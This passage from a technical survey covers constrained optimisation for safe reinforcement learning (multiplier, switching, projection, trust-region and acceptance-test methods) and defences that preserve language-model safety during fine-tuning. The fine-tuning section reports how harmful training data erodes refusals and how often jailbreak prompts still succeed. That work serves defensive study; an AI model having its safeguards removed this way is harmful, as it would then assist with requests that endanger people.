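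The choice of limit can also determine which method looks best. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at one limit where the curve is steep and another where it is flatter, such as 15 and 40 for the Goal task. They also raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one, because a method that meets the limit on average can still break it in individual runs.

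### Changing how the multiplier responds

Two methods from 2026 keep a single multiplier but change how the penalty reacts to a violation. *CSPO* adds a correction that depends on how quickly the cost responds to the parameters. If the excess is g and the cost gradient has length ‖∇g‖, the shortest step back to the limit has a length of about g/‖∇g‖. When the system is over the limit, the method raises the weight on the cost gradient from λ to

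λ + κg / ‖∇g‖²

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With an excess of 5 and κ = 0.5, the addition is 2.5 if the gradient has length 1 and 0.025 if it has length 10. In both cases the correction removes the same fraction of the excess per small gradient step. An ordinary quadratic penalty would correct much harder where the cost is steep and could overshoot.

The correction is zero when the cost is below the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. *CSPO* reports average costs within the limit of 25 on all nine simulated tasks. On the four navigation tasks, the method earned more reward than every competitor that also met the limit. Its margin over APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method without the gradient scaling, was small on the Goal task (23.8 against 23.1). On HalfCheetah, it earned 2,008, while the best competitor earned 2,871.

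The same comparison shows how much a controller's results can vary. On the Goal task with a cost limit of 25, the PID controller in *CSPO* earned a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, a controller earned 24.7 at a cost of 30.8 on a task with the same name, cost limit and software library.

The new method also has a parameter to tune, κ, which was 0.85 in the experiments with running robots and 0.3 in those with navigation. An adaptive version sets κ to the excess divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1, but when the limit is zero, almost any violation sets κ to 1. According to *CSPO*, the scaling also works less well when cost gradients are noisy, as they are when violations are rare.

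The other method recomputes the multiplier from scratch for each batch. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, smooth out the best multiplier for a fixed policy, which otherwise jumps from zero to its maximum at the limit. Their multiplier solves

C_mean + C_weighted(λ) = d + λ/β

unless the solution falls below zero or above a cap. C_mean is the average cost of the batch. C_weighted is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. The parameter β sets how strongly the multiplier reacts.

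Suppose the limit is 25, β is 0.1 and every episode has the same cost, so that both averages are equal. The multiplier is then zero up to a cost of 12.5, rises to 0.5 at a cost of 15 and reaches 2.5 at a cost of 25. The penalty starts well before the cost reaches the limit and, because nothing accumulates, falls as soon as the cost does.

Yu, Song and colleagues measured the share of training updates in which the cost exceeded the limit on two running tasks. It fell from 38.7% with plain multiplier updates to 6.7% for Ant, and from 41.7% to 13.0% for Walker2d. Ant's reward was almost unchanged. The multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as with plain updates, so a steady multiplier curve is not a reliable sign of a safe run.

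Starting the penalty early accounts for only part of the improvement. A simpler version that always starts the penalty at half the limit still violated the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. On HASARD, a set of tasks performed from first-person images, the full method met the cost limit on average in all 18 settings and earned the most reward of the methods that did so. But its cost was often well below the limit. In one setting, the cost was 12.8 and the limit was 50.

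Without an accumulating term, the method meets the limit exactly only if β suits the task. In the example with equal costs, a task that needs a multiplier of 2.5 settles at the limit. One that needs 2 settles at a cost of 22.5, which gives up some reward, and one that needs 5 settles at 37.5, far over the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues prove that the right β recovers the optimum, but calculating it requires the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training. Their theory covers small problems with a table of action probabilities, and their evidence for neural networks is experimental.

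### One multiplier for each state

When a constraint applies in every state, a single multiplier can't adjust the penalty for each state, and a table would need too many entries. A second neural network can instead take the state as input and output its multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the outputs of such networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. Raising the penalty at a dangerous state also raises it at similar states, some of which are safe. And once the policy learns to avoid a danger, the network gets few training examples of it and may stop penalizing it, so the policy returns to the dangerous behavior.

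Ordinary gradient steps on the network also distort the size of the multiplier update. Suppose the network outputs λ = w², where w is its only parameter. A gradient step that should raise λ by η times the excess raises it by about 4λ times that amount, so the multiplier hardly moves when it is near zero and overshoots when it is large.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead calculate each multiplier's target value with an augmented Lagrangian update, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) measures future violations from state s. They then train the network to predict these values, as in ordinary regression. The augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty makes the policy respond to violations immediately, while the network is still learning the new values. If the overall violation stays above 1/ρ, the method raises ρ, up to a maximum.

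They report that the method trained more stably than earlier ones, with better safety and reward, and that the learned multipliers help identify risky states. Their proof that the method finds the best policy assumes that the problem is convex in the policy, that each step is optimised exactly and that the network can represent the multipliers perfectly. They acknowledge that the usual way of making policy learning convex, through visitation frequencies, is hard to extend to a constraint on every state.

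Their implementation also has the problem of a zero limit. F(s) is a sum of future violations, so it is never negative, and the target for a multiplier is never below the multiplier's current value. In a state from which a collision is unavoidable, the target keeps rising however well the policy behaves. That may help the network mark such states as dangerous, but one can't tell from a high multiplier whether the policy could still avoid the danger.

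## Changing the direction of the update

Penalty and multiplier methods add a weighted cost gradient to the reward gradient, and the right weight is hard to find. Other methods handle the conflict by choosing the direction of each step. Switching methods follow one gradient at a time, projection methods remove the part of one gradient that opposes the other, and trust-region methods search for the best step within a small region around the current system.

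### Switching between reward and cost

A switching method measures the cost before each update and compares it with the limit d plus a small tolerance ε:

- θ_new = θ + α g_R if J_C(θ) ≤ d + ε
- θ_new = θ − α g_C if J_C(θ) > d + ε

Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, trace the idea to the mathematician Naum Shor. When there are several constraints, the method can use the largest violation as the cost.

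In the two-parameter example, with a step size of 0.1, no tolerance and a start at (0, 0), four reward steps take x to 1.18. Two cost steps bring it back to 0.98, one reward step takes it to 1.18 again, and the pattern repeats. Near the limit, a reward step raises x twice as far as a cost step lowers it, so it takes two cost steps to reverse the increase from one reward step. The reward steps also move y towards 1.

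This ratio corresponds to the multiplier λ* = 2. Upadhyay and colleagues explain informally that a switching method moves, on average, in the same direction as a multiplier method if cost steps make up a share λ/(1 + λ) of all steps, which is two thirds when λ = 2. Like λ, the ratio depends on the units of reward, so multiplying the reward by 10 would raise it to about 20 cost steps for each reward step.

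In the example, the system is over the limit two thirds of the time, by up to 0.2. A step size of 0.01 reduces the largest violation to about 0.02. The engineer should also keep only systems that passed the cost test, because the last system of a run may have failed it.

The convex guarantee follows from tracking the distance to the best feasible system θ*. Suppose that no gradient is longer than G, that training starts at a distance D from θ*, and that the step size is ε/G². A cost step from a system that fails the test then reduces the squared distance to θ* by more than ε²/G². So does a reward step from a system whose reward is more than ε below the best feasible reward. Since the squared distance starts at D² and can't go below zero, training can't consist only of such steps for long. Adding up the changes over

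T = D²G²/ε²

steps shows that the average of the systems that passed the test is within ε of the best feasible reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. This is the same rate as for multiplier updates in general convex problems. In the example, D² is 2 and G² is 20, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes at most 4,000 steps of size 0.005. The bound is pessimistic here, since x reaches the limit after only 69 steps.

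If both functions are strongly convex, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε instead. For an unconstrained convex problem, a smooth loss reduces the growth in gradient descent steps from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but Upadhyay and colleagues find that smoothness leaves switching at 1/ε². They attribute this to the abrupt change of direction at the limit, which resembles the kink in a hinge penalty with a very large weight.

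Soft switching mixes the two gradients, giving the cost gradient a share of 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the excess over the limit. In the example with β = 10 and small steps, x settles at about 1.06 instead of bouncing. It still exceeds the limit, much as it would with a quadratic penalty, but the engineer can offset the excess by training with a slightly stricter limit.

The guarantee is weaker for weakly convex problems, which become convex when a large enough bowl-shaped term is added. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a proof that switching reaches a nearly stationary point of such problems at the best possible rate, but that point may earn much less reward than the best feasible one. Switching does solve the cosine problem with a limit of 0.5 and a start at x = 1.2, where the hinge penalty failed. While the cost is over the limit, each update only reduces the cost, so x falls to π/6 and then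 stays near it. A run that starts exactly at π/2 still gets stuck there.

### Switching for policies

CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, applies switching to policy learning. It estimates the current policy's reward and costs before each update. If any costs exceed their limits by more than a tolerance, it takes a step to reduce one of those costs. Otherwise, it takes a step to increase reward. CRPO needs no Lagrange multiplier, and training can start from an unsafe policy.

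Gu, Shi and colleagues, in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, give its convergence rate for problems small enough to have a separate parameter for each action in each state. With S states, A actions and T updates, both the reward shortfall and the excess cost shrink in proportion to

√(SA / ((1 − γ)³T))

apart from logarithmic factors. The rate of 1/√T matches the convex one, even though policy learning is not convex in these parameters. The guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from the run, and the constants can be large. If SA is 100 and γ is 0.99, this expression falls to 1 only after 100 million updates.

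Frequent switching also leaves less training for the task. In one comparison by Gu and colleagues, CRPO spent 35.6% of its steps improving reward within the safe region. Their method, ESPO, spent 99.4% of its steps improving reward, either alone or while also reducing cost. ESPO follows only the reward gradient when cost is well below the limit, only the cost gradient when cost is well above it, and a combination in between. It also collects more data when the gradients conflict and less when they agree, which reduced the number of samples by 25–29%.

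### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient projection changes the reward update only when it would raise the cost, that is, when ⟨g_R, g_C⟩ is positive. It then replaces the reward gradient with

g_R′ = g_R − (⟨g_R, g_C⟩ / ‖g_C‖²) g_C

The new direction is at right angles to the cost gradient, so a small step along it leaves the cost unchanged to first order.

At (1, 0.5) in the two-parameter example, the reward gradient is (2, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0). Their inner product is 2, so the projected gradient is (2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Repeated steps keep x at the limit and raise y to 1, reaching the best feasible point, (1, 1).

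Projection also solves the earlier problem with reward −x² and cost (x + y)², where a plain reward step from (1, −2) broke the cost limit of 1. Moving in the projected direction, (−1, 1), keeps x + y at −1, so the system reaches (0, −1), which has the highest possible reward and a cost of exactly 1.

But the formula doesn't contain the limit. If training starts at (0, 0) and every step is projected, the cost can never increase, and training ends at (0, 1) with a reward of −4 instead of −1. A run that starts at (1.5, 0) ends at (1.5, 1), still over the limit. To enforce a limit, an engineer can take plain reward steps when the cost is well below it, project steps when the cost is near it, and take steps that reduce cost when the cost is above it.

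Near the limit, many methods add a cost-reducing step to the reward step, and the result depends on which of the two they project. At (1, 0.5), the cost-reducing direction is (−1, 0), and removing its component along the reward gradient leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The table shows how fast reward and cost change along the sum of the two directions.

| Projected direction | Sum | Change in reward | Change in cost |
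|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1) | +3 | +1 |
| Reward only | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Cost-reducing only | (1.8, 1.4) | +5 | +1.8 |
| Both | (−0.2, 1.4) | +1 | −0.2 |

A step improves both objectives only if both directions are projected. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that if only the cost-reducing direction is projected, the step can still oppose the original direction. Its method, PCRPO, therefore projects both, and it has the same three zones as ESPO. In a test on a simulated humanoid, PCRPO achieved better reward and safety than a version based on the original gradient surgery.

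*NeuronGuard* instead chooses at random which gradient to project, so that neither objective always has priority. In the example, its average step would be (0.4, 1.2), which raises the cost. Treating the objectives equally makes sense when both are preferences, but not when one is a requirement.

Two-way projection can also stop too early. At (0.9, 1), the two directions are exactly opposed, so projection reduces both to zero and x never reaches the limit. No small step from there, or from any other point on the trade-off curve, improves both objectives. Conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues, searches near the average gradient for the step that most helps whichever objective gains least. Like projection, it has no cost limit, so it may stop at a different point on the curve from the one the engineer wants.

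Noise in the gradient estimate biases the projected update because the same estimate determines how much is removed. Suppose the reward gradient has no true component along the cost gradient, but noise makes that component +1 in half the batches and −1 in the rest. Projection removes the +1s but keeps the −1s, so the average becomes −0.5 and the cost drifts down even though there was no real conflict. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that this kind of bias can prevent convergence to an optimum, and suggests making the gradient estimates more accurate.

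### Constrained Policy Optimization

A gradient is reliable only near the current system. Trust-region methods therefore limit how far each update can change the policy, usually by bounding the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the old and new action probabilities. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds the cost limit to this problem. It chooses the parameter change Δ as follows:

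maximise ⟨g_R, Δ⟩, subject to J_C(θ) + ⟨g_C, Δ⟩ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ

The cost constraint uses a linear approximation of the cost around θ. The matrix F measures how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities, so the last condition approximately bounds the KL divergence by δ.

If the trust region in the two-parameter example is a circle of radius 0.5, an unconstrained step from (0.9, 0.5) would go to (1.36, 0.71), which is over the limit. CPO raises x by only 0.1 and uses the rest of the step to raise y, reaching (1, 0.99), almost the best feasible point.

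If no step within the trust region can meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as much as possible. From (1.8, 0.5), it moves to (1.3, 0.5). The next step can then meet the limit, and it goes to (1, 0.9). In practice, CPO also tests each step and shortens it if necessary, which the next section covers.

Achiam and colleagues proved that when the linearised problem has a solution, the new policy's cost is at most

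d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes at any single state. A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but the bound can still be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. The bound also assumes exact gradients and an exact solution.

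Lim and Yoo (2025) report in *KFCPO* that later benchmarks found CPO unreliable on tasks with many inputs or only partial observations. They attribute this partly to the conjugate gradient method, an iterative calculation that CPO stops early to save time, and partly to the difficulty of balancing reward and safety. In their own tests, CPO earned the highest reward on the Point Goal task, but its average safety cost of 28.05 exceeded the limit.

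Lim and Yoo's method computes the step with a layer-by-layer approximation of F and gives the cost gradient more weight as the cost approaches the limit. It finished Point Goal with a cost of 21.46 and was the only method that consistently met the limit on two harder button-pressing tasks. Lim and Yoo also changed how the gradients combine and undid updates that moved the policy too far, so the comparison doesn't show that the conjugate gradient method caused CPO's violations.

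### Making progress on cost and reward together

With a cost limit of zero, CPO can have the opposite problem and be too cautious. Wagner and colleagues demonstrate this in a task with two states. The system earns a reward for entering the second state, where one of its two actions is unsafe. The best policy always enters and then takes the safe action. But at first the policy sometimes takes the unsafe action, so entering more often would raise the cost, and CPO never makes entry more likely. If the initial policy enters half the time, the trained policy can never earn more than half the available reward.

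Their method, SB-TRPO, requires only part of the largest possible cost reduction. If c* is the lowest cost within the trust region, the new policy must satisfy

J_C(θ_new) ≤ J_C(θ) − β (J_C(θ) − c*)

and earn as much reward as possible subject to that. The safety bias β is at most 1. At β = 1, the rule is essentially CPO with a limit of zero. A smaller β leaves room to improve reward in the same step, so the method needs no separate recovery phase.

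In the two-parameter example, let the cost be the amount by which x exceeds 1, with a minimum of zero. At (1.5, 0.5), CPO uses the whole step of 0.5 to reduce cost and moves to (1, 0.5), where the reward is −1.25. With β = 0.6, x has to fall by only 0.3, so the step can also raise y by 0.4. This leads to (1.2, 0.9), where the reward is −0.65. The system is still over the limit, but later steps continue to reduce the excess.

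The practical algorithm is less efficient than the exact solution. It calculates one full step for reward and another for cost, then mixes them, using as much of the reward step as the required cost reduction allows. In the example, the mixture leads to (1.2, 0.58), and y increases only a fifth as much as it does with the exact solution. Wagner and colleagues use the mixture because the exact solution is numerically fragile in large networks.

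For problems with finitely many states and actions, the exact update provably reaches the lowest possible cost, and then the highest reward at that cost, for any β strictly between 0 and 1. The practical version is guaranteed only to reduce cost when the step is small enough. Such a step also preserves or improves reward if the reward gradient and the cost-reducing step are at most 90 degrees apart, but reward can fall if the angle is larger.

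The comparison used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero and β = 0.75. The table gives the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero, followed by the share of episodes without violations. TRPO-Lagrangian combines trust-region steps with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 11 (81%) |
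| Point Push | 0.33 (79%) | −1.2 (77%) | −0.49 (78%) |
| Car Push | 0.38 (71%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.19 (89%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.09 (79%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| Hopper | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 72 (60%) |
| Swimmer | 48 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 1.3 (33%) |

SB-TRPO earned positive reward on every task, while CPO did so on only two. But on the Car Goal task, a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, compared with 18% of CPO's. C-TRPO, a related method that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies, had violations in only 11% of episodes, but its reward was −1.9. If a single collision would be a catastrophe, none of these policies is safe enough for that task. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards when the system is in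 use.

On the Car Circle task, the angle between each update and the reward gradient was mostly 60 to 70 degrees for SB-TRPO. For CPO it was mostly 90 degrees or more, which suggests that CPO spent much of its training in recovery.

In theory, every β below 1 eventually leads to the same cost and reward. In the experiments, however, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made the policies safer and reduced their reward. Over a finite run, β therefore works much like a penalty weight, although one value was good enough for all seven tasks. SB-TRPO also can't directly enforce a positive cost limit, because its objective is always the lowest possible cost.

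### Protecting safety while a language model learns a task

Companies that let customers fine-tune a language model need to preserve its safety training, even if some of the customers' data is harmful. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with projection. At each step, it calculates a task gradient from the customer's data and a safety gradient from a small trusted set of harmful prompts. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient. To first order, the combined step therefore always reduces the safety loss.

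Their safety loss compares the model's full output probabilities on the trusted prompts with those of the original model, which gives the model more to learn from than a fixed refusal sentence does. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples from a sentiment-classification task, replacing 5% to 25% of them with harmful examples, and counted unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Method | Unsafe responses, 5% harmful data | Unsafe responses, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
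|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.0% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.3% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.9% |

Mixing in safety examples worked about as well as SafeGrad when little of the data was harmful, but much worse when more of it was. The average cosine between the gradients was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 with 100%. SafeGrad also kept unsafe responses below 6% on average with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

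Some of the benefit comes from the safety loss. With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad produced 4.4% unsafe responses, compared with 11.7% when Yi and colleagues replaced its safety loss with ordinary training on refusals. Mixing in safety examples gave 32.7%. Projection probably explains much of the difference between 32.7% and 11.7%, but SafeGrad also adds a separate safety gradient at every step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection. The full method used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning, while the version with ordinary refusal training used about twice as much.

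Zhang, Ma and colleagues protected a larger set of directions in their January 2026 study, which found frequent gradient conflict even with harmless data. They treated the gradient of each weight matrix as a matrix and ranked its directions by strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code, so the safety gradient is nearly low-rank. This may be partly because short refusals give the gradient fewer tokens to vary over than long solutions do.

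When the task and safety gradients conflict, their method, SPF, removes everything in the task gradient that lies along the strongest safety directions:

G′ = G − U Uᵀ G

SPF removes about ten safety directions from the task gradient of a weight matrix. If the safety gradient affected only the first row of the matrix, ordinary projection would remove one pattern of changes to that row, while SPF would block every change to it. Blocking the whole row can protect the model on prompts other than the one that produced the safety gradient. A single refusal example was enough to estimate the directions, which overlapped by more than 80% with those from a full batch.

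The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests before and after five passes through the fine-tuning data. The harmful dataset contained 100 examples.

| Model | Before | Harmful data, ordinary | Harmful data, SPF | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
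| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | 14.5% | 0.3% |

When the training data was harmful, SPF kept each model at its original level of safety, so Mistral still complied with almost a quarter of harmful requests. Projection likewise left the toy system at x = 1.5 when it started there. A model that starts over the limit therefore also needs safety training.

Fine-tuning on mathematics data with SPF made the models much safer than they had been at the start. Zhang, Ma and colleagues explain that SPF removes task updates that reduce safety but keeps those that happen to improve it. Mathematics and general knowledge scores were almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. But those tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they would not reveal whether a model had started refusing too much. Protecting 100 or more directions noticeably reduced mathematics accuracy.

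The protection lasted through longer training. After 20 passes through a coding dataset, Llama's compliance reached 45.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 25.0% with the best competing defence, but stayed close to zero with SPF. Prompts designed to defeat safety training still worked in some cases. After five passes through the coding data with SPF, the strongest attack succeeded 17.6% of the time against Llama and 33.6% against Mistral, although both original models were far more vulnerable.

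Zhang, Ma and colleagues also bound the damage from curvature. If L is the greatest curvature of the safety loss, η the learning rate and g′ the projected gradient, one step can raise that loss by at most

(L/2) η² ‖g′‖²

Apart from a noise term, the bound on damage to safety over a whole run is Lη times the reduction in task loss, so halving the learning rate η halves the bound. The proof assumes that the removed directions contain the whole gradient of the safety loss, but using a single example and ten directions only approximates this. The rise in curvature that Guo and colleagues found is another reason to measure safety throughout a long run.

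### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training can have the opposite side effect and make a model worse at following instructions or answering factual questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reverse the projection. Their method, OGPSA, calculates gradients on a few hundred examples of helpfulness and truthfulness and finds perpendicular directions u_j of length 1 that span them. It then changes the safety gradient g_S to

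g_S′ = g_S − Σ_j ⟨g_S, u_j⟩ u_j

To first order, the safety update then leaves performance on those examples unchanged. OGPSA removes these components at every step, even when they would have improved general ability.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples. The table shows results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. StrongReject and WildChat test safety, IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA consists of factual questions. Higher scores are better.

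| Test | Llama before | Llama, DPO | Llama, OGPSA | Qwen before | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| WildChat | 15.8 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| SimpleQA | 1.90 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 1.57 | 3.35 |

For Qwen, OGPSA improved on ordinary DPO in all four tests. For Llama, it recovered most of the lost instruction following, but its StrongReject score fell by almost 12 points. An engineer with a strict safety limit might have to reject the Llama result, because OGPSA protects general ability but doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

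Sun and colleagues also report that OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama, when supervised fine-tuning preceded DPO. The average gain is the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, so tests with very low initial scores can affect it heavily. Qwen's SimpleQA score was 0.53 with ordinary training and 3.03 with OGPSA, and this difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

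OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in 10,000 general examples. The reference data determines what it protects. In the DPO experiments with Qwen, helpfulness examples alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.94, while truthfulness examples alone raised it to 3.17. The directions also go out of date as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50, slightly below ordinary DPO's.

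## Accepting or rejecting each update

Gradients measure how safety changes only near the current system, so an update in a carefully chosen direction can still produce an unsafe system. An acceptance rule checks the system that results from each proposed update before keeping the update.

### The rule and its guarantee

At each step, training does the following:

1. Compute a candidate from the current system, by any method.
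2. Measure the candidate's cost.
3. Keep the candidate if its cost is at most d.
4. Otherwise, halve the step and test again, or return to the current system after a fixed number of attempts.

CPO shortens its steps with a similar line search.

If training starts from a feasible system and measures the cost exactly, every system it keeps is feasible. This follows by induction, because the next system is either the current one, which is feasible by assumption, or a candidate that passed the test and so has a cost of at most d.

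This argument holds even if the reward or the cost is non-convex or discontinuous. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.5, a run that starts at x = 0.2 climbs to π/6 and stops there, as it should. The candidates can come from a badly tuned optimiser or poisoned data, because a bad candidate only wastes a test.

The guarantee doesn't cover the candidates that fail. A robot that tests candidates among pedestrians could injure someone before rejecting the policy responsible, so the tests have to use a simulator or recorded data.

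### Stalling at the limit

A run that stays safe can still miss the best feasible system, even in a convex problem. In the two-parameter example, suppose training starts at (0, 0) and proposes reward steps of size 0.1. Every step points towards the reward's maximum at (2, 1), so y is always half of x. After three steps, the system is at (0.976, 0.488), where the reward is −1.31. A fourth step would raise x to 1.18, over the limit of 1, so the rule rejects it. After four halvings, the step is short enough to be accepted, and further steps, each shorter than the last, move the system towards (1, 0.5).

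The reward there is −1.25, although the best feasible point, (1, 1), has a reward of −1. Any further reward step, however short, raises x above 1. Training stalls because each step combines a useful increase in y with a forbidden increase in x, and the rule can only keep or reject the whole step.

Feasible-direction methods avoid this by looking for a direction that raises the reward without breaking the limit. One such method, gradient projection, reaches the best feasible point when it starts from (1, 0.5).

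*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) instead limits how fast the cost may approach its limit. A simple rule would let each step cover at most half the remaining distance to the limit. In the example, x then goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925, while y rises at its normal pace to 0.59 and eventually reaches 1. The paper proves that, if the update problem always has a solution, a run that starts with a stable controller keeps it stable, and a run that starts close to stability converges to it.

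Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, allow for curvature in the cost by defining a small region of parameter changes that they can certify as safe. If ℓ bounds the curvature of the cost near θ, a change Δ is safe whenever

J_C(θ) + ⟨g_C, Δ⟩ + (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ d

The method replaces each proposed update with the closest one that satisfies this condition. At (1, 0.5) with ℓ = 1, the proposed step (0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (−0.003, 0.083). The system moves slightly away from the limit and gains most of the available increase in y.

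In practice, the method measures the safety of several recent candidate updates and uses the results to predict how combinations of them would behave, so it doesn't need the cost gradient. The calculation has one variable per stored candidate, however large the network is. The method then tests the chosen combination. If the combination fails, the method increases ℓ and tries again. Training begins with a certified backup controller plus a neural network that initially outputs zero, which provides the safe start that the induction requires.

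The guarantee depends on the test, which Cao and colleagues run on a chosen set of safety-critical scenarios because they can't check every situation. They also estimate ℓ from observed changes, since its true value is hard to compute for a neural network.

They name conservativeness as the main limitation, because the projection doesn't generate new directions. In the two-parameter example, the stall would return because every reward step from (0, 0) lies on the same line, so no combination of steps can raise y without also raising x. Random differences between batches would normally supply other directions.

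The two experiments were small. In one, a network learned to imitate a curve under the constraint that its output stay between −1.4 and 1.4, which it did at every point tested. In the other, a controller for a moving mass learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. Its behaviour moved closer to the expert's, but it could still reach its target from the states where the backup controller could.

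*SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of parameters before training on a new task, then projects every update onto that region. In two grid worlds, this preserved safety on the original task while the policy learned another, whereas methods that only discouraged large changes did not preserve it. The certificate applies to situations like those in the demonstration data used to build it.

### Replacing the exact test with a sample

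Real tests estimate safety from a limited number of trials. Suppose a robot may have a collision on at most 1% of its trips. If its true collision rate is 1%, the probability of n trips without a collision is 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 trips without a collision support the claim that the rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence.

The 95% means that a robot with a collision rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how many of the candidates were unsafe.

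If one collision occurs, the same claim requires 473 trips. A limit of 0.01% requires 29,956 clean trips.

The test also rejects many safe robots.

| True collision rate | Chance of 299 clean trips |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A robot that collides at half the permitted rate still fails the test more than three quarters of the time. A test that tolerates a few collisions would reject fewer good updates, but it would have to run longer.

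For costs other than yes-or-no events, the test uses an upper confidence bound, a number that is at least as high as the true average cost with probability 1 − δ. The rule accepts a candidate only if this bound is at most d. Two common formulas for m independent trials are:

- Hoeffding's inequality: mean + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)), for costs between 0 and b
- Student's t-test: mean + t s / √m, where s is the standard deviation of the measured costs and t is a number from a standard table

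Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, but it can be very loose. For 299 clean trips, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% instead of 1%, and reaching 1% takes 14,979 clean trips.

The t-test usually gives a tighter bound, but it assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is badly wrong for rare events. If no collisions occur, s and the bound are both zero, so even two collision-free trips would appear to prove perfect safety. For rare yes-or-no events, the exact calculation behind the figure of 299 is a better choice.

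### Testing many candidates

A 5% error rate applies to a single test. Suppose training produces twenty unsafe candidates, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh data. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A neural network may go through thousands of updates, which is one reason engineers often test only the finished model.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests. With twenty candidates, each gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the requirement from 299 to 597 clean trips. If the number of candidates is unknown, candidate j can be given 0.05/(j(j + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 0.05, however long the run lasts. The 20th candidate then needs 900 clean trips and the 1,000th needs 1,673.

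*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a shrinking allowance of this kind for AI agents that edit themselves. The paper acknowledges that such an agent may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

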